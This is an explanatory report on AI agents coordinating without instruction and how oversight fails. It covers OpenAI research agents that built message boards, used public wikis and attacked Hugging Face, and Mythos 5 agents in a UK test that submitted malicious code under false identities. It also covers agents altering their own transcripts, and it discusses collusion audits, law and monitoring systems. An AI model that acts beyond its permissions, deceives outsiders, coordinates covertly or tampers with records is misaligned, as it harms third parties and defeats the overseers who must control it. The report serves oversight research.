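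The alert of 19 July concerned new activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Some of these agents ran on a different research model, related to GPT-6 Astra. That model had played no part in the first effort, but its agents used material that the earlier agents had left behind and so could build on it.

OpenAI's staff were monitoring the runs and could intervene, but they stopped the runs only once they saw the activity as a problem with the agents' behaviour as well as with the software.

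### How much the case can show

The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise on a large scale without anyone asking them to. But only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents running joined the board. Most of the agents that joined were copies of one model, trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Copies are likely to understand one another's abbreviations and make similar judgements, as Anthropic's experiments also suggest. Agents from rival companies might find it harder to cooperate or have less reason to try.

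The agents in the tests also lacked the filters and detailed instructions that OpenAI's customers get. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and supporting software from its products, the tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. This preliminary figure is reassuring about break-ins in OpenAI's products, but it does not measure how often agents would start talking to each other. It also offers no reassurance about training and testing, where the coordination arose and OpenAI did not use these protections.

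Evidence about the causes comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 7 July, and the scope they had agreed with the company did not include the earlier training. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

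The researchers estimate that their data for the week they studied cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. Some messages went through other channels, some transcripts break off early, and agents had altered parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The alterations found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers cannot rule out subtler ones.

The researchers could not read all the transcripts, because there were over a thousand and many were millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading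 about. One described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

The number of messages and the existence of the attack are firmer findings than the rest, because they do not depend on an AI model's judgement. The findings about the agents' motives, the share that considered telling a person and the usefulness of their cooperation rely at least partly on such judgement.

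Nobody has yet rerun the incident with one cause removed, as Vaid did in the experiments on cheating. Such an experiment could give some agents only solvable tasks, or use a model that had never trained with the collaboration tool. OpenAI's list of causes is plausible, but without such an experiment we can't tell which of them were necessary.

### The public wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which described similar behaviour on the open web. They had searched for traces of AI agents after the Hugging Face attack and found that OpenAI's agents had been using a dormant German wiki for software developers. Over six weeks, agents posted 18,000 messages there under 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents chose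 their own names, so the number of agents may differ from the number of names.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the report's timeline. Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting links on the German one on 24 May. A human moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June, but from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down.

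The agents seem to have shared answers because their tasks had a time limit. Willison describes the work as web research, whereas Ars Technica thought it was probably a test of hacking ability. If Willison is right, the habit was not confined to hacking tests, where agents are primed to look for weaknesses. The test edits also came one day before the first request in OpenAI's internal store. Since the two channels appeared in different places within a day of each other, something the agents had in common, such as their training, is a more likely explanation than a single accident.

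Von Arx and her colleagues worked from public pages, so they could see what the agents posted but not their reasoning or how OpenAI had rewarded them. Willison speculates that training may have taught later agents which wiki to visit. Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that researchers had found other sites. Reuters, quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks without disclosing it, and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

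### Mythos 5 in a British test

A smaller case involved a model from a different developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing seven models on a hacking challenge between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

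One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. Coordination began in a similar way at OpenAI, but AISI does not report anything like the organised groups on OpenAI's message board, and most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

The conditions were permissive here too. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. Other agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so removing impossible tasks would probably reduce this behaviour without ending it.

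## Why joint behaviour escapes tests, monitors and the law

OpenAI owned all the agents on its message board and had logs of most of what they did, yet eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the board and the decision to stop the tests. Someone investigating two rival shops would have much less evidence. The shops' pricing programs belong to different owners and never exchange messages, and an outsider sees only two lists of prices.

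### Testing agents one at a time

A test of one agent cannot reveal a property that only a group has. For example, the two advertising agents described earlier defer to their manager only when tested separately.

In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general limit on such tests. If the offers of two bidders in an auction tend to rise and fall together, the seller can lose money even though each bidder's own record looks like an honest competitor's. An auditor who reads one record at a time will flag these bidders no more often than honest ones, however long the records are.

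Agents' decisions can be linked without anyone planning it. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in a simulated auction, each under three different sets of instructions. They then removed the variation in bids that the visible features of each order could explain. The remaining variation had a correlation of 0.053 between agents running on the same model, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Between agents on different models, the correlation was 0.0001. The effect is small, but it appeared without any messages between agents, so two firms that build on the same model could have linked bids without knowing it.

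Developers can test agents together, as Anthropic did in its pricing game and Andon Labs does in its Arena, but there are far too many possible groups to cover. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 210 teams of four, even before anyone varies the task or the instructions. Small variations can matter a great deal. In Vaid's teams, a single sentence in the instructions accounted for most of the early cheating. A developer also cannot easily test its agent with a rival's unreleased one.

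In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* called for test environments in which agents interact with other systems. It also proposed standard IDs for agents, which would help investigators work out whose agents took part in an incident.

### Nothing to find in the messages or the code

Investigators of human cartels look for meetings, emails and written agreements. Programs that reach high prices just by reacting to each other leave no such evidence. Reading the source code does not help much either, because, as Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, the code of programs like those of Calvano and colleagues shows no intent to collude.

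Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) add in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that code reviews are expensive and can expose trade secrets. If the program is a neural network, reviewers also learn little from its code about how it will behave.

A regulator could instead run the program on invented market data, but it could try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the real market might produce others. A firm could also hide bad behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. And a program that keeps learning may behave differently a month after it passes the test.

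Even when agents exchange messages, they can sometimes coordinate without a monitor noticing. Open messages can also be too numerous for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on an AI model to read most of the OpenAI transcripts, and it made serious mistakes. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, expect that future systems may involve thousands of agents and millions of interactions a day, far more than people could review.

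### Ordinary business can look the same

Without messages as evidence, investigators have to compare the sellers' behaviour with how independent competitors would have behaved. Calvano and colleagues could calculate the competitive price because they chose the demand formula and the sellers' costs themselves. In a real market, an investigator usually knows neither.

Prices that move together are weak evidence of coordination. Hartline, Long and Zhang give the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher then. High prices are also ambiguous because, as Pai and colleagues warn, they may come from unstable or incomplete learning.

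The problem is worse outside pricing. Economists have a theory of what competitive prices should be, but Idowu and colleagues note that for new uses of AI, nobody may have established what normal behaviour looks like. If ten coding agents make the same mistake, they may have copied one another, or they may share a model that tends to make it. Someone who has only the finished code cannot rerun the agents to find out which.

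### Statistical screens

A screen is a calculation that flags suspicious patterns in prices or bids for investigators. According to Idowu and colleagues, electricity regulators routinely check whether prices have become unusually similar and whether several firms are holding back supply at the same time. Public buyers look for bidders who seem to take turns winning. Some screens use machine learning trained on past cartel cases, and researchers have found that a screen trained in one country can work in another.

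Screens trained on human cartels may not detect joint behaviour by pricing programs. Calvano and colleagues' programs often settled on different prices, Ye's sometimes charged less when demand was high, and Klein's undercut each other for long stretches. A screen for rigid or matching prices would miss many of these cases.

False alarms are a problem too. Suppose, with invented figures, that sellers collude in 10 of 1,000 markets, and that a screen catches all ten but also flags 5% of the honest markets. It would flag about 60 markets, about 50 of them honest. That is acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer look, but not if it leads directly to a fine.

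In some markets, a screen must be very insensitive just to keep its false alarm rate at 5%. Xu and colleagues studied auctions in which bidders compete to supply the next block of transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Their data covered 24 days and 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. Ordinary pairs of bidders behaved so similarly that a screen could keep false alarms at 5% only by ignoring correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. Collecting more data did not lower the threshold, because the similarity was not due to chance.

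The link that Xu and colleagues measured between agents using the same language model was about a tenth of the lowest of these thresholds. The comparison is rough because the two markets differ, but it suggests that this kind of screen would miss such a link.

Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators should count independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove coordination. One firm can lawfully bid under several names. When the researchers grouped 40 bidding identities in the Ethereum auctions by operator, they found only 23 operators, and a standard measure of market concentration more than tripled. Regulators could not use such a count to show collusion, but it would help them find markets with fewer independent bidders than there appear to be.

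### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a way to audit a seller using only that seller's data. The audit is based on the seller's regret, meaning the profit it gave up, which the two-price example from the theory of threats illustrates.

| Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller earns | Other price would have earned | Profit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 10 | 15 | 5 |
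| High | Low | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Low | High | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Two sellers who both stay at High fail, because each forgoes 5 a week. Sellers who take turns at High also fail, because each forgoes 6 in the weeks when it charges High, or 3 a week on average. Two sellers who both stay at Low pass, because they forgo nothing.

The calculation takes the rival's price each week as given and ignores how the rival would react later. A seller that stays at High therefore fails the audit whether it fears retaliation or has misjudged its customers. The auditor only has to establish whether the seller is competing, and doesn't have to settle whether high prices without threats count as collusion.

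The audit measures the seller's swap regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most in the rounds where the seller charged that price. Swap regret is the total gain from these replacements divided by the number of rounds. A simpler comparison with the best single price for the whole period can miss collusion.

In an example from Hartline, Long and Zhang, two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed, but both charge 0.66. The first seller offers 0.30 to customers it recognises as unwilling to pay much. No single price would have earned this seller more than its two prices did, so it passes the simpler comparison. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its swap regret is positive.

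### What the audit needs

For each round, the auditor needs the price, the amount sold and the probability the program assigned to each possible price. The auditor does not need the source code or the rival's prices.

The auditor needs the probabilities because nobody observed what the seller would have sold at other prices. Suppose a program charges Low with 5% probability and sells one unit when it does. The auditor counts this as 20 units, to make up for the 19 rounds in 20 when the program charges something else. Over many rounds, this gives a correct estimate on average.

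The original audit worked only if the program had some chance of charging every price in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, dropped this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the program had no chance of charging. The auditor assumes such a price would have sold as much as the next lower price the program might have charged. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. A seller that never tries Low therefore cannot pass by claiming that nobody knows what Low would have earned.

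The audit also needs a lot of data. Let r be the amount of regret per round that the regulator will tolerate. The test reliably passes sellers whose regret is at most r and fails those whose regret is at least 2r if the number of rounds is at least

2 × ln(2k²/f) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, f is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict and m is the smallest probability with which the program uses a price. If there are two prices, the highest price is 1, r is 0.1, and f and m are both 5%, the formula gives about 1.8 million rounds. A shop that set a new price every minute would need more than three years to complete them, or about 139 years if there were ten prices.

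These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a regulator might learn enough from much less data. Still, Hartline and colleagues consider the audit more suitable for online markets with very frequent sales. A seller of petrol or flats might never produce enough data.

### False alarms and misses

A seller who charges High out of ignorance forgoes the same 5 a week as a colluding seller, and so also fails the test. Hartline and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, because good pricing algorithms are readily available and a firm that wants to make money has little reason to use a bad one. This argument is less convincing for a small shop that sets prices by a rule of thumb and has never colluded with anyone.

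The more worrying errors are misses, which can happen when the auditor does not know the seller's costs. A price cut brings in more sales, but each sale is worth less to a seller with high costs, so a price that is too high for a low-cost seller may be right for a high-cost one. The audit gives sellers the benefit of the doubt by using whichever plausible cost makes their regret smallest.

Hartline and colleagues tested this with two Q-learning programs whose costs were 0.1 and 0.2. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 when calculated from its true cost, but fell to about 0.003 if the auditor thought its cost might be as high as 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

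Both programs had arrived at prices that would have been competitive for products with higher costs, though neither had misreported its own costs. Regulators could reduce the problem by investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry, or by requiring suppliers of pricing software to record the cost that each customer enters.

A regulator that audited both sellers would catch collusion without threats. In the earlier example, the learner, which charges about half the monopoly price, passes because it has no regret. Its rival, which picks prices at random, fails by a wide margin because it earns an average of an eighth of the monopoly price per round, when it could earn nearly half that price by always charging slightly less than the learner.

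Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that both sellers must have low swap regret for prices to become competitive. A regulator that audited only the largest seller, or only sellers that use learning programs, could miss the seller that keeps prices high.

The audit must also tolerate the ordinary mistakes of honest sellers. Xu and colleagues warn that agents whose bids are linked may fall within that tolerance, though their argument depends on how noisy the honest market is.

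### Why the law looks for an agreement

Passing or failing such an audit does not currently directly affect whether a seller has broken cartel law. In the United States, the main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Some rulings in the 1930s and 1940s found firms guilty of collusion without proof that they had communicated. Hartline and colleagues explain that more recent decisions require an express agreement. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

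A plaintiff can use circumstantial evidence, but parallel prices alone are not enough. Other evidence must tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

Courts have a practical reason for tolerating parallel pricing. In a 1988 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote that such pricing is undesirable but that devising a remedy courts could enforce is "close to impossible". A judge cannot sensibly order a shop owner to ignore competitors' likely reactions when setting prices.

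This objection is weaker when a program sets the prices. A regulator could require that the program keep its regret low, and could check its records for compliance without knowing what anyone was thinking. Hartline and colleagues propose making a failed audit a violation in itself. That would need new legislation or a change in how courts interpret existing law. The audit would also need a lot of data, which would limit where it could be used.

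European Union law also covers "concerted practices", which need not amount to an agreement but still involve some contact between the firms. A firm may adapt on its own to the prices it sees rivals charging. But in 2016 the European Commission objected to container shipping companies signalling future price rises through public announcements. Idowu and colleagues report that the Commission did not fine the companies but made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. Two programs that respond only to current prices make no announcements that a regulator could stop.

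Cartel law also concerns separate firms, so it would not cover cheating that spreads among one company's coding agents, or the message boards that OpenAI's agents built. Yet these involved more open coordination than most algorithmic pricing.

### California's law on pricing algorithms

In October 2025 California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, through *AB 325*. The bill prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if the user or supplier coerces someone else into adopting the recommended price.

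California's definition of a common pricing algorithm covers any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price, according to Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability*. The definition as quoted there does not distinguish between public and private data, so it covers a broader range of data than the restrictions in the RealPage settlement. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the law does not affect a firm's own pricing program.

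The law also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint now only has to make an agreement plausible, and need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) calls this more permissive than the federal rule, and warns that the ban on coercion creates legal uncertainty. The looser standard could matter for pricing programs, because a plaintiff whose case proceeds can usually demand internal records that an outsider would never see.

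But unless there was coercion, the plaintiff must still eventually prove an agreement. In *AB 325 and SB 763*, the lawyers Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith sum up the bill as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard".

California's new provisions on shared pricing algorithms, which took effect on 1 January 2026, deal mainly with shared suppliers and leave a gap for programs that learn independently. If neighbouring petrol stations rented the same software, it might well count as a common pricing algorithm, but the stations would be liable only if they had agreed to restrain trade or if someone had coerced them. If two shops each developed their own program and both programs learned to keep prices high, the provisions would not apply at all.

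### Borrowing from the fight against human cartels

Idowu and colleagues go through the methods that authorities use against human cartels and propose a counterpart for AI agents in each case.

| Method | Use against human cartels | Proposed use with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from public contracts, prison | Lower rewards, fewer tools, exclusion from the market |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first firm to confess | Protection for the first agent to break ranks or report |
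| Monitoring | Screens and audits | Complete logs, other agents acting as overseers, random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids, easier entry for new firms | Less information about rivals, a more varied and changing set of agents |
| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Outside audits, gradual deployment, a shutdown switch |

They describe their work as mainly conceptual, and most of these ideas remain proposals. They cite a simulation by Chica, Guo and Lerman in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing platforms. The researchers penalised programs for charging more than the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty increased. A large enough penalty can therefore change what the programs learn. But the penalty applied to the price itself, so it would also penalise an honest seller with above-average costs.

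There is also evidence that variety among agents reduces collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and co-authors, who found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and when they used different algorithms. Xu and colleagues report that in later work by Keppo's group, prices rose by about 22% with similar agents and 7–10% with varied ones, so variety reduced the problem without removing it. Calvano and colleagues' results for larger and changing groups of sellers are consistent with this.

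Leniency is harder to apply to pricing algorithms. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel to the authorities. A Q-learning program contains no comparable evidence, because nothing in its table of numbers marks a high price as collusive.

Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that needs no confession. An authority would guarantee the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if its rivals then retaliated. Suppose a rival in the two-price example answers a price cut with two weeks at Low. Over the three weeks, the seller that cut its price earns 15, 6 and 6, a total of 27, compared with 30 for staying at High. If the authority tops up each 6 to 10, the total becomes 35, and retaliation no longer deters the cut. In theory, both sellers would then cut their prices immediately, and the authority would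 never have to pay.

This remedy addresses only threats. It would probably do nothing about programs that stay at High because they tested Low in the same weeks, so an authority would first have to find out which mechanism was causing the behaviour.

Sanctions also depend on knowing whom to punish. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change a penalised model slightly and release it under a new name with a clean record. It may also be unclear whether the fault lies with the company that trained the model, the firm that deployed it or the platform where the agents met. When the behaviour arises only from the combination of two agents, changing either one might have prevented it.

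## What human review adds, and where it fails

A person reviewing AI agents has to notice a problem, judge whether it matters, and have the authority and time to stop it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had noticed the message board and could have stopped the run, but decided they did not need to. The moderator of the German wiki noticed the agents' edits and cleaned up the pages, but had no power over the agents, which came back two weeks later.

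Stopping can take time, even when people have decided to stop and have the authority to do it. OpenAI began shutting down its hacking tests on 19 July. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was off, but they found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

### Markets that mix people and programs

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner tested whether prices would stay competitive if people set them, by putting people and Q-learning programs in the same simple market. Two or three sellers offered an identical product to 60 simulated buyers, who each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if it cost no more than 4. Sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. After each round there was a 95% chance of another, which gave people an incentive to value future profits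 that matched the programs' discount factor of 0.95.

In 2021, Werner recruited 313 people to play three games online. They faced new human rivals each time and could not talk to each other. The programs had trained against one another beforehand and had stopped learning. For the mixed markets, Werner chose the program that scored best on a measure combining high profit with being hard to exploit.

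| Sellers in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person and one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people and one program | 1.32 |
| One person and two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with a program made no significant difference to the price, but replacing both pushed it almost to the monopoly level. German petrol stations showed the same pattern, with higher margins only where both competitors had adopted the software.

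Three people started out more competitive than three programs, but with experience their average price rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, when it no longer differed significantly from the programs' price. People who are paid according to their profit can therefore also end up colluding tacitly, at least in a market this simple.

Prices were lowest with two people and one program, although the difference from three people was only weakly significant. The program charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charged 1. To keep it at the monopoly price of 4, both people had to charge 4 in the same round, and most pairs never managed to. Buyers benefited from this failure to coordinate, though nobody was trying to protect them.

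A person facing two of these programs could also exploit them by charging 3 whenever they returned to 4, then 1 while they punished the cut. This earned 180 and 20 in alternate rounds, an average of 100, compared with 80 for staying at 4. Werner estimates that 29% of people played this way in the last game, while 48% cooperated at the monopoly price. Against a single program, the same strategy averaged 105, less than the 120 from cooperating, but 29% of people still used it.

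The results for mixed markets depend heavily on which program people compete with. Werner cites an experiment by Normann and Sternberg in which one program playing tit-for-tat made three-seller markets more collusive than markets with only people. In both experiments the participants were sellers, and nobody had asked them to watch for collusion. These studies help show what changes when programs replace people who set prices, but not how well a supervisor would do.

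### Accepting what the machine suggests

Human supervisors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

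The radiologists were trained and had all the evidence in front of them, and the task was part of their normal work. People who supervise agents often have less evidence. But the radiologists judged one image at a time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to supervising agents.

Evidence about people who work with agents is less discouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. The figures don't show whether they caught more mistakes this way, and each user was mostly watching their own agent,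 so they would not have seen a pattern across many people's agents.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret. Building managers reportedly accepted most of the rents that RealPage's software recommended. They may have stopped thinking about the recommendations, or most of the recommendations may have been good for their buildings.

### How many reviewers approval would take

Suppose that N agents each take k consequential actions an hour, and that a reviewer needs m minutes to assess one. The work then requires

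N × k × m / 60

reviewers at any moment. As an illustration with invented rates, 100 agents that each take 6 such actions an hour, at 2 minutes each, would keep 20 reviewers busy. For 1,200 agents, roughly the number on OpenAI's message board, the figure is 240. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40 would take about 1,000 staff.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that actions arrive evenly and no reviewer is idle. In practice, actions would arrive in bursts, so a queue would form and the agents would have to wait. The organisation could then hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or let reviewers spend less time on each action. The last option costs the least and is the hardest to see from outside, since the records would still show a human approval for every action.

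Reviewing a random sample takes less work, but it is a poor way to catch joint behaviour. Suppose one agent saves a file and another reads it. Each action looks innocent alone, and only the two together reveal that the agents are exchanging messages. If reviewers check 5% of actions at random, the chance that they check both halves of an exchange is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. Out of 1,000 exchanges, they would see about 50 of the saved files and 50 of the reads, but only two or three complete exchanges, and the two halves of those might go to different reviewers.

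Reviewers would achieve more with the same effort if they looked at everything all the agents did during a random 5% of hours. They would see about 50 complete exchanges, provided both halves of an exchange usually fell within the same hour. What reviewers sample can therefore matter more than how much they sample.

Better sampling is only possible for someone who has access to all the agents, which neither of the two shops' managers has.

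### Stopping first and judging afterwards

An automatic halt can take effect without anyone understanding what is happening. During the crash of May 2010, a five-second pause in trading was enough for prices to steady. The following month, American regulators approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved by 10% or more in the previous five. Programs trade thousands of times a second, so people would have no time to judge without a pause like this.

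An automatic pause needs a sudden, measurable signal. Pricing programs that gradually raise prices over a year would never trigger one. Pauses also cause disruption when nothing is wrong, so the threshold has to be high enough to keep them rare.

OpenAI now relies on AI monitors to check its own agents and alert staff to problems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system as of 18 August. Simple detectors run continuously and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators, which examine an agent's actions and its available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered. If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They "are expected to pause the activity" unless they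 can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The important change under the new rule is that staff need a reason to let a run continue, and "we have seen this and it is probably fine" is not enough. In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Responders had confirmed that the activity behind the 27 June alert was real, so a similar alert should now lead to a pause if the monitor gives it the highest priority.

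The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it covers. It applies to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Previously, OpenAI concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and left some runs with tools unmonitored.

In November, OpenAI added a faster way to carry out a decision to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds. Every job has to request output from the model repeatedly, and the system works by refusing the next request, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site. Halting can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are stored briefly before they are checked again. If the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests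 until it is working again. The monitors can also pause a job without waiting for a person if the risk seems serious enough.

A central list of jobs addresses the problem staff had in July, when they were still finding versions of the model days after deciding to shut it down. The 35-second halt matters less than it might seem to, because an alert and the decision that follows can take up to an hour, and agents posted about 400 messages an hour on average in the first three hours of the July message board. An hour is still far shorter than eight weeks. But a fast halt helps only if a person or monitor decides to use it. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert that did not lead to the expected stop as one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures.

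Other changes reduce reliance on the alert. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement-learning run. People would then exercise judgement at a point where there are few decisions and more time to make them.

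We don't yet know how well the monitors handle groups of agents. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only minor ones, but those cases mostly involved one model acting alone. The message board would have been fairly easy to catch, because agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they had found one another. Two pricing programs that use tables of numbers would be harder to catch, because they write nothing a monitor could read.

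AI monitors can also save human attention for the actions that need it. In one mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming product, a second model checks any action that requires extra permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It lowers the formula's k, the number of actions each agent sends to a person, but the person then depends on the second model to choose the right ones.

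### Rules built into the market

Another option is to build rules into the shared environment that apply automatically. *Institutional AI* tests this in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, make two products. Every round, the firms choose how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total supply rises. Without such rules, the firms often divide the market, with each dominating a different product.

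The experiment compared three versions of this market. The first had no rules about collusion. In the second, the firms' instructions included a written ban. In the third, a program checked the public results of each round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, and punished firms according to a published list of penalties. A first offence led to a warning, and further offences led to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, then suspension from the market. Firms could work their way back to good standing by competing again.

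The logic is the same as for any penalty. If collusion earns a firm Δπ more per round, the penalty costs it S, and p is the chance that the penalty follows, collusion does not pay when

p × S ≥ Δπ.

In the first example of the two shops, each earned 10 a week at high prices and 6 at low ones, so Δπ is 4. A fine of 35% of profit would cost a shop 3.5 and would not deter it even if certain. A fine of 100% would cost 10 and would deter it if the shop had at least a 40% chance of being fined.

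The table shows the share of each version's 90 runs that ended in collusion. The measure of collusion combines how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with a competitive market.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |

The written ban made little difference, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, three of which paired models from different companies. These results are evidence against relying on instructions alone.

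The effect may be smaller than it appears. The enforcement program checked for specialisation and dominance, and the researchers scored the results on the same two measures, so the firms may have learned to avoid those signs without competing fully. The paper warns that firms might game fixed thresholds. Profits also fell, but partly because of the fines. The firms under enforced rules also received a new notice about their status every round, and these reminders may explain part of the effect.

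Deterrence alone did not keep the firms within the rules. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 runs needed at least one penalty. The researchers also had to choose the thresholds, which they based partly on the competitive and monopoly outcomes they had calculated for this market. A real regulator could seldom set thresholds this way.

In such a system, people write the rules beforehand and can read the log of every penalty afterwards, but nobody has to approve a firm's decisions while the market is running. If the rules are wrong, the program will enforce the mistake in every round until somebody notices.

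### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must let them understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law does not generally require a person to approve each action, but when a system identifies someone from biometric data, two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

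These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed earlier that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 will not cover most of the cases in which agents have developed joint behaviour. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the pricing of life and health insurance, but not of petrol, rented homes or goods in a shop. The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a system reaches the market, which would include tests like those at OpenAI. And the duty is to oversee a particular system, so two firms could each comply fully while nobody watched how their systems affected each other.

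### When approval is worth having

The best argument for human approval is that it sometimes works. In the British government's test, the maintainer of a public software project refused an agent's malicious code. The maintainer had one request to consider, knew the project well and lost nothing by saying no. A person in that position can also object to something no rule covers, which an automatic check cannot do.

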